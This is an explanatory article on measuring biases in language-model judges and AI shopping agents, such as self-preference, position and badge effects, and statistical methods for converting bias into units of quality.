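Because of regression to the mean, when a strong model and a weak one get the same score, the strong model's answer is more likely to have been underrated and the weak model's overrated. The outside judges' scores had a correlation of 0.66, which implies a reliability of about 0.79 for their average. So if two models differ by one point in average quality, the stronger model's answers will still be about 0.2 points better on average than the weaker model's answers with the same score.

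A bias that both outside judges share can also make a fair model seem to favour itself. Suppose both judges give half a point too much to answers with headings and lists. A plain answer with the same score is then half a point better, so a model that writes plainly and judges fairly will pick its own answers more than half the time. The outside judges may also favour particular models, since Awuni and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves.

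A stricter tolerance doesn't correct errors in the scores themselves. Two judges with the same bias could give equal scores to unequal answers, and those answers would count as equal even at a tolerance of zero. When Yang and colleagues varied the tolerance from zero to 0.75 points, LongCat's bias stayed between 27 and 34 points, which shows only that the result doesn't depend on the exact tolerance.

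The wide-gap pairs give a rough idea of how large an error the outside judges would have to share to explain a model's preference for its own answers. When the scores were at least 2.5 points apart, Qwen3-235B picked the better answer 86 per cent of the time, which is about 0.73 in log-odds per point. On equal pairs, it picked its own answer about 59 per cent of the time, a shift of 0.36 in log-odds. If the outside judges underrated its answers by half a point relative to the others, that would explain its entire preference. Explaining LongCat's preference would take an error of nearly two points, which is much less plausible.

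Yang and colleagues also had three experts sort 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. The experts and the 0.25-point rule agreed on whether two answers were equal in 79.8 per cent of pairs, on cases deliberately chosen to be difficult. But the comparison didn't cover which answer was better in unequal pairs, so it can't show whether the errors favoured particular models.

### Measuring the gap instead of removing it

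Evaluators can also leave the quality gap as it is and compare the judge's verdicts with a reference. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three outside models vote on which answer was better. They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate those answers received in the outside vote. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3 per cent against Llama-3.1-70B, while the outside models gave them 54.5 per cent, so there was no sign of self-preference. The outside vote agreed with people on 74 of 100 pairs, but the method assumes that the outside models' biases are small or cancel out.

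*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a similar method on medical answers. It subtracts the rank that a judge gives its own answer from the average rank that other judges give the same answer. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out, and this can reveal self-preference even in a model that writes poor answers. The method also assumes that the other judges are right on average.

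Chen, Wang and colleagues assume the additive model but measure bias in percentage points, so the same shift gives a lower score when the quality gap is wide. Two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, scored 2.6 and 0.6 points, although their shifts in log-odds were almost the same, at 0.11 and 0.09. The gap was wide for QwQ, whose answers already won 92.4 per cent of the outside vote.

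A judge that guesses at random causes a larger problem. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, had a bias score of 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased towards themselves. But a small model that guesses will pick its own answers 50 per cent of the time. If those answers deserve to win only 8 per cent of the time, the model will appear to have a 42-point bias even though it doesn't favour itself.

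### The evaluator quality baseline

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a rival's, and measured the probability that the judge would still vote for it. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that had also lost to the rival, and measured the probability again. The difference is the evidence of self-preference:

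excess = P(vote for own losing answer) − P(vote for another model's losing answer)

If the judge is simply bad at assessing answers to that question, both probabilities will be high and the excess will be near zero.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier studies, including the two from 2025 described above. The table shows the results for the Qwen2.5 judges in comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B.

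| Parameters | Votes for own losing answer | Votes for another model's losing answer | Excess (points) | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | −0.01 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 | −0.09 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 | 0.15 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 | 0.58 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 | 0.91 |

The smallest model was guessing, and its apparent self-preference disappears. The trend reverses, with larger models favouring themselves more. Some of that increase could still come from differences in answer quality. When a 32-billion-parameter model loses to Llama-3.1-70B, its answer may be only slightly worse, whereas a weaker model's losing answer may be much worse. Roytburg and colleagues found that using only models of similar overall accuracy gave consistent but less precise results. This reduces the concern, though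 two losing answers can still differ in quality.

About half of the earlier findings lose statistical significance against this baseline. In the main results table, 28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset remain significant. Roytburg and colleagues also report that 44 per cent of the experiments show either no self-preference or negative self-preference, and that evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference previously measured.

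The last figure mostly reflects a flaw in the earlier measure, which counted every vote for the judge's own losing answer as self-preference. The remaining bias can still be large in individual cases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62 per cent of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 43 per cent of the time. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 voted for its own losing summaries 18 percentage points less often than for other models' losing summaries. Because these differences run in opposite directions, they partly cancel out in an average over all judges.

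A judge may also find its own mistake convincing because it would make the same mistake again when checking. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues compared the judge's wrong answers only with other models' answers that were wrong in the same way. The results were again consistent but less precise.

Some earlier figures also come from very few cases. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer 86 per cent of the time on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Their figure gives seven opponents equal weight, even though weak opponents rarely solve a problem that this model gets wrong. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test, they had only 20 wrong answers, and the average probability of a vote for the model's own answer was 54 per cent. Chen, Wei and colleagues also found that reasoning at length before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference,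 but Roytburg and colleagues, using the new baseline, found that the benefit was inconsistent and that some Qwen models became more biased.

### Does it matter who the judge thinks wrote the answer?

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having models choose from the same list of 200 ready-made story elements. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 items. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices half the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

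Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher. But most of the other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues then controlled for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

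That is good evidence against a general tendency towards self-preference among these judges, but not against self-preference in individual judges. When the researchers let the effect vary between judges, its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on which quality was scored. Some judges may well have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down, as Yang and colleagues also found.

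In a second experiment, the judges saw each selection labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and the label was false half the time. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own. All ten judges gave higher scores with that label. For six of them, "your own selection" raised the score above its unlabelled level and "another language model" lowered it.

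This comparison is the cleanest in these studies because the selection is the same with both labels, so nobody has to establish that two pieces of work are equally good. The effect also appeared with full-length research proposals, where the label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. These results don't show that judges recognise their own work without being told, so they are more relevant when a model knows it is reviewing its own draft than in the many evaluations that hide the author.

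### When is "no difference" evidence of equality?

Chae and colleagues also wanted to show that the judges' own selections and those of other models were equally good in the second experiment. They paired selections whose average scores from the judge were within 0.25 points of each other. They found that the true author had no significant effect on the scores, and took this as a sign that the matching had worked. But, as with Usami and colleagues' strict prompts, the test may have been too imprecise to find a difference. For one of the four qualities, how far the story elements depend on each other, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the author's effect ran from −0.06 to 0.27 points. The label's effect on the same quality was 0.57 points, so the data don't rule out a quality difference almost half that size. This doesn't undermine the label result, because that result doesn't depend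 on the pairs being equally good.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that two options are equal. The researcher decides how large a difference would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method to check whether rewriting answers in a different tone or at a different length had changed their quality. People compared 250 rewritten answers of each kind with the originals on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equally good. The researchers set the margin at 0.30, so they had to rule out averages of 2.70 or lower and 3.30 or higher.

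The lowest average was 2.94, for the overall quality of answers that differed in length. In an ordinary test, this was not significantly different from 3 (p = 0.086). The equivalence test gave much stronger evidence of equivalence. At the 5 per cent level, it amounts to checking that a 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside the margin, and the interval was about 2.88 to 3.00. With only ten pairs and the same average and spread, the ordinary test would still show no significant difference, but the interval would run from about 2.62 to 3.26, so the researchers could not claim equivalence.

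The conclusion depends on the margin, which has to be small compared with the bias under study. An error of half a point could explain Qwen3-235B's entire preference for its own answers, so a useful margin for Yang and colleagues' pairs would be well below that. Each model would also need its own test, because an average over all models could hide that one model's answers are underrated and another's overrated. Even then, equivalence on average only means that the differences don't consistently favour one side, and individual pairs could still be unequal.

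### Would the preference survive a real difference in quality?

Pairs of equal quality can't show whether an evaluator always leans towards its own answers or does so only when it detects no difference, however well the pairs are matched. LongCat picked its own answer about 81 per cent of the time when the scores were equal, a shift of about 1.43 in log-odds. It picked the better answer 87 per cent of the time when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart. If the worse answer in such a wide-gap pair is LongCat's own, its accuracy should fall to about 62 per cent if self-preference adds a constant shift, but stay at 74 per cent or higher if LongCat favours itself only when it detects no difference. Both explanations fit the results on equal pairs, and the wide-gap pairs mostly compared other models' answers.

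The studies with wrong answers come closer, because one option was better. Qwen2.5-72B's 19-point excess on MMLU shows that self-preference can change a choice between a right answer and a wrong one. But the model had itself got these questions wrong, and it voted for other models' wrong answers 43 per cent of the time. Its latent margin in favour of the right answer was therefore only about 0.3, so the choice was close for this judge even though the measured gap was wide.

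## How much quality can an irrelevant cue outweigh?

Most people will understand a bias more easily as a difference in quality than as a shift of 1.2 in log-odds. For some AI shopping agents, a product in the bottom row of a web page needs a customer rating a quarter of a star higher to have the same chance of being chosen as one in the top row.

To express a bias in this way, an evaluator varies the cue and the quality independently and fits a formula to the choices:

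log-odds of choosing A over B = a × (A's lead in quality) + b × (cue on A − cue on B)

Here "cue on A" is 1 if A carries the cue and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient a is the value of one unit of quality, and b is the bias shift. If B carries the cue, A needs a quality lead of b/a to cancel it, so b/a is the exchange rate between the cue and quality. It equals the distance the cue moves a psychometric function, but a fitted formula can estimate it for several cues and several kinds of quality at once. Economists use the same ratio, with price as the quality measure, to estimate what people will pay for a feature. *PriceBench* (2026) does this for 28 language models that make bookings.

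The ratio is also easier to compare between studies than b alone, because it stays the same when all choices become more random. But if a model hardly responds to quality, a is close to zero, and even a weak cue will seem to outweigh a very large quality gap.

### Do shopping agents notice the better product?

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated online shop called ACES. An agent gets a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and has to buy one that would suit a typical person. The products come from Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines.

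In the first tests, all eight listings were identical except that one had a lower price or a higher rating, which made it objectively better. The table shows how often each agent bought one of the other seven.

| Agent | 1% discount | 10% discount | Rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
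| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(These are the figures in the paper's appendix. Its introduction gives GPT-4.1's failure rate on ratings as 16 per cent.)

An agent that chose at random would fail 87.5 per cent of the time, so GPT-4o's failure rate was not far from chance when the options differed only by a tenth of a star. Newer versions were usually better, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated option four times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and Allouah and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering.

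The agents' explanations suggest that some treated the eight products as identical. Others noticed the better one but passed over it, either for no stated reason or because they preferred the "standard" price or suspected a pricing error. Suspecting an error is not absurd, but it is a poor reason to reject a 1 per cent discount.

### What is the top row worth?

Allouah and colleagues then varied several features at once. For each category, they generated 500 pages with the same eight products in a random order. They multiplied each product's price and number of reviews by random factors, and moved its rating up or down by at most 80 per cent of its distance from five stars. They also randomly placed "Sponsored" badges, "Overall Pick" badges (an endorsement by the shop) and warnings that only a few items remained.

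They fitted a conditional logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to choices among many options. Each product gets a score:

U = position + badges + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ × rating + β₃ ln(number of reviews) + product constant

The probability of choosing it is e^U divided by the sum of e^U over all eight products. The product constant covers whatever stays the same from page to page, such as the brand. These are the main coefficients:

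| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| One rating point | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Logarithm of price | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Logarithm of number of reviews | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row offsets a rating about 0.25 points lower (1.224 / 4.913). Price enters as a logarithm, so the top row also offsets a price about 2.1 times as high (e^(1.224/1.623)). It offsets a competitor having about 19 times as many reviews. Sampling error is modest, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.22 to 0.28 rating points, or 1.9 to 2.3 times the price, if the errors in the coefficients are independent.

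| Equivalent in quality or price | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, in rating points | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Top row, as a price multiple | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Best position against worst, in rating points | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Best position against worst, as a price multiple | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| "Overall Pick", in rating points | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
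| "Overall Pick", as a price multiple | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

About the same price difference offsets the top row's advantage in Claude and GPT-4.1, but the rating lead that offsets it is half as large in GPT-4.1, which responds more strongly to ratings. Gemini seems to have almost no row bias, but it is biased against the second column, and its best and worst positions are nearly as far apart in rating points as GPT-4.1's. The large price multiples are partly extrapolations, because only about 1 per cent of the listings had their price doubled or more.

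The same experiment in a text-only shop shows why the ratio is useful. When Claude got a numbered list of products instead of a screenshot, the coefficient for "Overall Pick" rose from 1.06 to 2.54. The coefficient for ratings also doubled, so the badge was worth 0.26 rating points, little more than the 0.22 in the visual shop. Most of the apparent increase in bias came from the agent choosing more consistently.

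How much quality a cue appears to outweigh can also depend on the unit. Allouah and colleagues repeated the visual experiment with a prompt that told agents to ignore position and mentioned that the user was price-sensitive. The price increase needed to offset the advantage of the top row for Claude fell from 105 per cent to 11 per cent. Measured in rating points, the advantage rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.29, because Claude now gave much more weight to price and less to ratings.

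Exchange rates can also change while the prompt stays the same. Between August and late September 2025, the price premium that a top-row position could offset rose from 17 to 40 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed about the same for Claude and GPT-4.1.

### Does one exchange rate hold everywhere?

A single exchange rate between cue and quality assumes that their effects add up and that each unit of quality counts equally. The two ACES experiments contradict this. In Claude's coefficients, a 1 per cent discount adds only 0.016 in log-odds, compared with 1.224 for the top row. These coefficients predict that Claude would miss the discounted product among eight otherwise identical ones about 87 per cent of the time, nearly as often as an agent choosing at random, but it did so only 0.5 per cent of the time. For a rating lead of 0.1, they predict a failure rate of about 82 per cent, but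 the observed rate was 28.7 per cent.

More consistent choices would scale up every coefficient equally, so they can't explain the discrepancy. Even if every coefficient were ten times as large, a place in the top row would still outweigh a 1 per cent discount. When the products are otherwise identical, either a small discount must count for far more or position must count for far less. Both would follow if agents compare one attribute at a time, and in the extreme case there would be no fixed exchange rate between position and price.

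In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how large a price increase a cue could offset. They showed a model two nearly identical products, either headphones or coffee machines, with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a cue to one description. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26 per cent, until the model chose it only half the time. Each product carried the cue equally often and appeared equally often in each position.

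This method avoids the ceiling effect that occurs when a cue wins every time at equal prices. At equal prices, GPT-4o nearly always chose headphones whose description mentioned a printed serial number over headphones without that sentence, and always chose headphones described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers. But the serial number offset a price difference of only 2.0 per cent, compared with 12.9 per cent for the best-seller claim. Six cues that each won at least 95 per cent of the time at equal prices offset price differences ranging from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent.

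Position also mattered much less here than in ACES. For price-sensitive models, coming first offset at most 3.2 per cent of the price, while in ACES the top row offset 91 to 113 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Claude. The main reason is probably price sensitivity, although the models and layouts also differ. Without a cue, each extra percentage point on the price lowered GPT-4o's log-odds of choosing an option by about 1.1. In ACES, where ratings, reviews and brands also varied, it lowered the log-odds for Claude and GPT-4.1 by only about 0.016.

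An average exchange rate can mislead, as it did for one of the cues. One product was described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the first 72 per cent of the time, a shift of 0.94 in log-odds. At the average rate of 1.1 per percentage point of price difference, a difference of less than 1 per cent should have cancelled this shift, but it took 22.3 per cent. The wording may have reduced the effect of price on GPT-4o's choices. Alternatively, the wording may have decided about half the comparisons and had no effect on the rest. GPT-4o would then still choose the first product about half the time overall, even when its higher price had ruled it out in every comparison the wording didn't affect.

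Price sensitivity also complicates comparisons between models. For Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, the best-seller claim outweighed a price difference of more than 110 per cent. But when two identical products differed in price by 10 per cent, Nova Micro chose the more expensive one 44 per cent of the time, so the 110 per cent figure mostly reflects its low sensitivity to price.

Some evidence suggests that the effects of cues add up. When Buecheler and colleagues tested a popularity claim, a recommendation and a scarcity warning in every possible combination, they found no sign that one cue changed the effect of another, but with six pairs of products they could have missed moderate interactions. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tests whether context changes how models trade quality against price. It estimates this tradeoff from 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium product,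 and compares purchases for pleasure with purchases for practical use.

### Position and length in rankings of AI systems

When a judge ranks AI systems, quality can be measured as each system's strength in the Bradley-Terry model. Strength is already in log-odds, so a cue's coefficient is the difference in strength that the cue can offset. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* estimates the systems' strengths and the judge's biases together, using GPT-4's verdicts and scores on MT-Bench.

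| Cue | Estimate | Win rate against an equally strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Coming second | 0.165 | 54% |
| Answer longer by one standard deviation | 0.163 | 54% |
| System from the judge's own family | 0.411 | 60% |

If one system is stronger than another by 0.1, showing the weaker system's answer second is enough to make it the favourite. Judging every pair in both orders would cancel this effect, but the MT-Bench comparisons were unbalanced. Claude-v1's answers were shown second far more often than first, while the reverse was true for LLaMA-13B. After the corrections, about one in ten pairs of systems swapped places in the ranking.

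The estimates are less certain than the paper suggests. It calls the position effect significant, but the printed 95 per cent interval runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero. The second figure may be missing a minus sign, since the interval would then be centred on the estimate of −0.165. The paper gives no interval for the family effect. It also concludes that GPT-4 prefers longer answers regardless of their content, but a system's longer answers may also be better than its shorter ones.

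### When the cue and quality go together

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, from July 2026, shows that this last problem can be impossible to solve with more data. Suppose a judge's verdicts imply strengths of 2 and 1 for two long answers and 1 and 0 for two short ones. Those may be the answers' true qualities. But if the judge adds 1 to every long answer, the long answers' true qualities are 1 and 0, the same as the short ones'. Both explanations predict the same result for every comparison, so no number of comparisons can show which is correct.

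In general, if x is the amount of the cue in an answer, θ its quality and c the judge's bias, then for any number δ the verdicts stay equally likely after the change

θ → θ + δx, c → c − δ

The paper confirmed this on real verdicts in 48 sets of answers. Even with 26 times as many comparisons, the data contained no information about how much of an answer's strength came from bias. Position doesn't have this problem, because the same answer can appear first in one comparison and second in another.

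Statistical software will still produce an estimate of c, because the usual fitting methods penalise large coefficients. This amounts to assuming that quality is unrelated to the cue, so any relationship between length and apparent strength is counted as bias. The assumption was true by design in one test, where each answer was a list of true and false statements about the Moon and half the answers had impressive-sounding clauses that added no information. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the ranking identified 50 per cent of the five best answers before the correction and 82 per cent after it.

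The correction did harm when longer answers were better. On human-rated summaries of news articles, it lowered the share of the best summaries identified from 52 to 43 per cent. In simulations, it stopped helping once the correlation between cue and quality reached between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on the strength of the bias and the number of answers. It also lowered the same measure from 86 to 79 per cent with a simulated unbiased judge.

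An evaluator can avoid this problem in two ways. The first is to obtain a few trustworthy verdicts and use the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In tests on 60 sets of answers, this rule never approved a harmful correction when it used ten or more such verdicts, but even with 40 it approved only 59 per cent of the helpful ones. The second is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. If the extra words really add nothing, the two versions have the same quality, so a preference between them measures the bias directly. ACES also avoids the problem by comparing options of the same quality, because it shows every product in many positions, with and without each badge.

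The family effect of 0.411 on MT-Bench doesn't have this protection. GPT-4 was the judge, so OpenAI's systems always carried the cue and other companies' systems never did. Favouritism and a real advantage for OpenAI's systems would produce the same verdicts, and the estimate may largely reflect the fitting method's tendency toward small coefficients. Using judges from several families could separate favouritism from a real advantage, if we assume that the other judges show no similar favouritism.

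### What if the cue is evidence?

The main objection to calling these effects biases is that many cues are informative. Popular products are often good, and experts who recommend a coffee machine may know something that isn't in its description. A rational chooser should take such cues into account and rely on them most when the other evidence is balanced.

By Bayes' rule, an endorsement that is three times as likely to go to the better of two options as to the worse one should shift the log-odds by ln 3, or 1.10, in favour of the endorsed option. This raises a 50 per cent chance to 75 per cent. If the chooser was 98.2 per cent sure of the other option, its confidence should fall only to 94.8 per cent. A rational chooser therefore responds to weak evidence exactly as the additive model describes, and finding that a cue changes more close choices than easy ones does not show that the chooser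 is biased.

The size of the shift should match how reliable the cue is. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) makes this point about expert labels, which should be weighted according to how reliable their sources are for the task. In the recruitment test, the chief executive's endorsement shifted GPT-4o's log-odds by about 0.7, which would be correct if such endorsements went to the better of two applicants twice as often as to the worse one.

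The same calculation applies to the "Overall Pick" badge in ACES. If the badge goes to the best of eight products with probability r, and otherwise to one of the other seven at random, the badge should add ln(7r / (1 − r)) to a product's log-odds. Assuming each model chooses products at rates that match the probability it assigns to each being best, Claude's coefficient of 1.06 would be right if r were 29 per cent, and Gemini's 1.90 if r were 49 per cent. Neither value of r is obviously unreasonable for a real shop. The experiment assigned the badge at random, but nothing available to the agents revealed this.

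Some of the responses that Buecheler and colleagues found also look sensible. A recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6 per cent of a coffee machine's price to GPT-4o, while one from audio experts was worth only 1.9 per cent. GPT-4o's preference for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" is harder to defend, because the other product's description gave the same information in different words.

The objection is weaker when the task defines quality by criteria that the chooser can check. In the recruitment test, the endorsement adds nothing for a judge that has read the résumés correctly. A judge that often misreads résumés might still do better by taking the chief executive's endorsement into account. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a version of this for models with a fixed way of responding to a source. Consulting the source improves accuracy only if its reliability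 exceeds a threshold that depends on the model's own competence, so the same endorsement can help one judge and harm another.

Position in a random order carries no evidence about quality. An agent might reasonably assume that the top row matters, since real shops often put their most relevant products there, but it can't use this defence after the prompt has told it not to be influenced by position. In ACES, this instruction reduced the value of the top row from 0.26 to 0.18 rating points for Claude, and from 0.14 to 0.11 for GPT-4.1. (Allouah and colleagues say that the instruction made no significant difference to Claude's position effects, but its top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, more than three standard errors.)

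### Telling the model how reliable the cue is

The evaluator can assign other cues at random and say so in the prompt. Any remaining shift is then a bias, provided the model understood and believed the statement. Random assignment without that statement is not enough. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) made other people's answers uninformative on average and found that models followed them much more when the prompt attributed them to human experts than to friends or other AI models. The paper describes this as pure sensitivity to the framing of the source. But a model that hasn't been told that these experts are no better than chance has good reason to trust experts more than friends.

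Evaluators can also state how reliable the cue is and compare the model's response with the correct one. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, did this with multiple-choice questions that had four options. They told two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, that a predictor had chosen a particular answer, and that it was right with probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong answers at random. The correct shift in log-odds is

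ln(3r / (1 − r))

This is −1.85 for a predictor that is right 5 per cent of the time, zero at 25 per cent (the chance level) and 4.04 at 95 per cent. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent should therefore have increased the shift by 5.89, but it increased by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the predictor was no better than chance or always wrong.

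When the prompt said more plainly that a professor thought an answer was not correct, both models correctly moved away from it. But they also followed suggestions from sources that deserved no trust. Telling them that the user's dog favoured an answer shifted the log-odds by at least 2 on average, which would be appropriate for a predictor that was right 71 per cent of the time. One of Qwen's reasoning traces includes the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition." A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still had a positive effect of about 0.44.

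Guo and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for the additive model. They ran each question hundreds of times with and without a suggestion to measure the shift it caused at many levels of initial confidence. For answers that a model chose between 10 and 90 per cent of the time without the suggestion, the average shift was nearly the same at every starting level. However, the shift varied a lot between individual questions. All the models tested had 2 to 4 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

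Once the correct shift is known, an evaluator can convert only the excess into units of quality:

excess in units of quality = (observed shift − correct shift) / a

If the "Overall Pick" badge went to the best of eight products 20 per cent of the time, the correct shift would be 0.56. Claude's excess would then be (1.06 − 0.56) / 4.913, or about 0.10 rating points, less than half of the badge's total effect of 0.22. If Claude were told in the prompt that the badge was random and the shift stayed at 1.06, the whole 0.22 would be bias.

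## Should close choices count for more or for less?

A badge that sways a judge as much as 0.22 extra rating points would will change few purchases unless the products are already close in quality. Researchers disagree about how much such changes matter, and the answer depends largely on how the verdicts will be used. Some treat close choices as the proper test of a judge, because easy ones hide its biases. Others expect judges to be inconsistent when options are nearly equal and think this does little harm.

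### The case for testing close choices

In BiasRecBench, GPT-4o's biases did not show when the choices were easy, and many of the choices developers give to judges are close by design. In best-of-n selection, for example, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a judge picks one. Because the answers come from the same model, they are often about equally good.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called SAGE around this contrast. It has 650 questions with two sets of six answers each. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. These are the shares of pairs on which the two verdicts did not match:

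| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Average of 13 models | 14.7% | 41.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, which matches the results for Gemini but not for GPT-5-Chat. The figures for people come from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions. Different students judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people as well as inconsistency within one person.

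An inconsistent verdict does no harm if the two answers are equally good, and SAGE doesn't measure how much worse the rejected answer was. Feng and colleagues do show that inconsistent judges tend to be inaccurate. Across the 13 models, inconsistency correlated at 0.80 with the error rate on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and at 0.89 with the error rate on questions from RewardBench 2. But these models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models may be both more consistent and more accurate.

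Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the cost directly. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer won, with ties broken at random. The outcome measure is

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

where each quality is an average over prompts, taken from reference scores supplied with the data. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which looks respectable, but its recovery was only 21.0 per cent. It picked the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random choice.

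Most of the variation in scores was between prompts, because some prompts led to poor answers from every model. A judge that gives low scores to answers to those prompts gets a good overall correlation, but this doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so about two-thirds of the pairs were tied.

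GPT-5 could detect differences in many of these tied pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent of pairs, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. On pairs tied only in GPT-5's scores, its accuracy ranged from 66.3 per cent for small gaps to 94.1 per cent for large ones. But direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget.

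Easy pairs would have hidden the judge's difficulty with close choices. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0 to 67.2 per cent, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four answers. Recovery is limited as a measure because it gives only the share of the available improvement that the judge achieved. If the four answers are nearly equal, little quality is lost even at zero recovery, so an evaluator should also report how large the improvement could have been.

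### Why inconsistency between near-equals may cost little

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that position flips, contradictory preferences and disagreement with people are poor indicators of whether a judge can rank texts, because all three occur mostly in close pairs, where they harm the ranking least.

The argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model. If one text is stronger than another by Δ, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts are ln s(Δ) and ln s(−Δ). These differ by exactly Δ, so reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood of the whole record of comparisons by Δ. When Δ is 0.1, the expected verdict is only 1.1 times as likely as the opposite one, and a reversal is unremarkable. A reversal is strong evidence that the judge has made an error when Δ is 4, because the expected verdict is then 55 times as likely.

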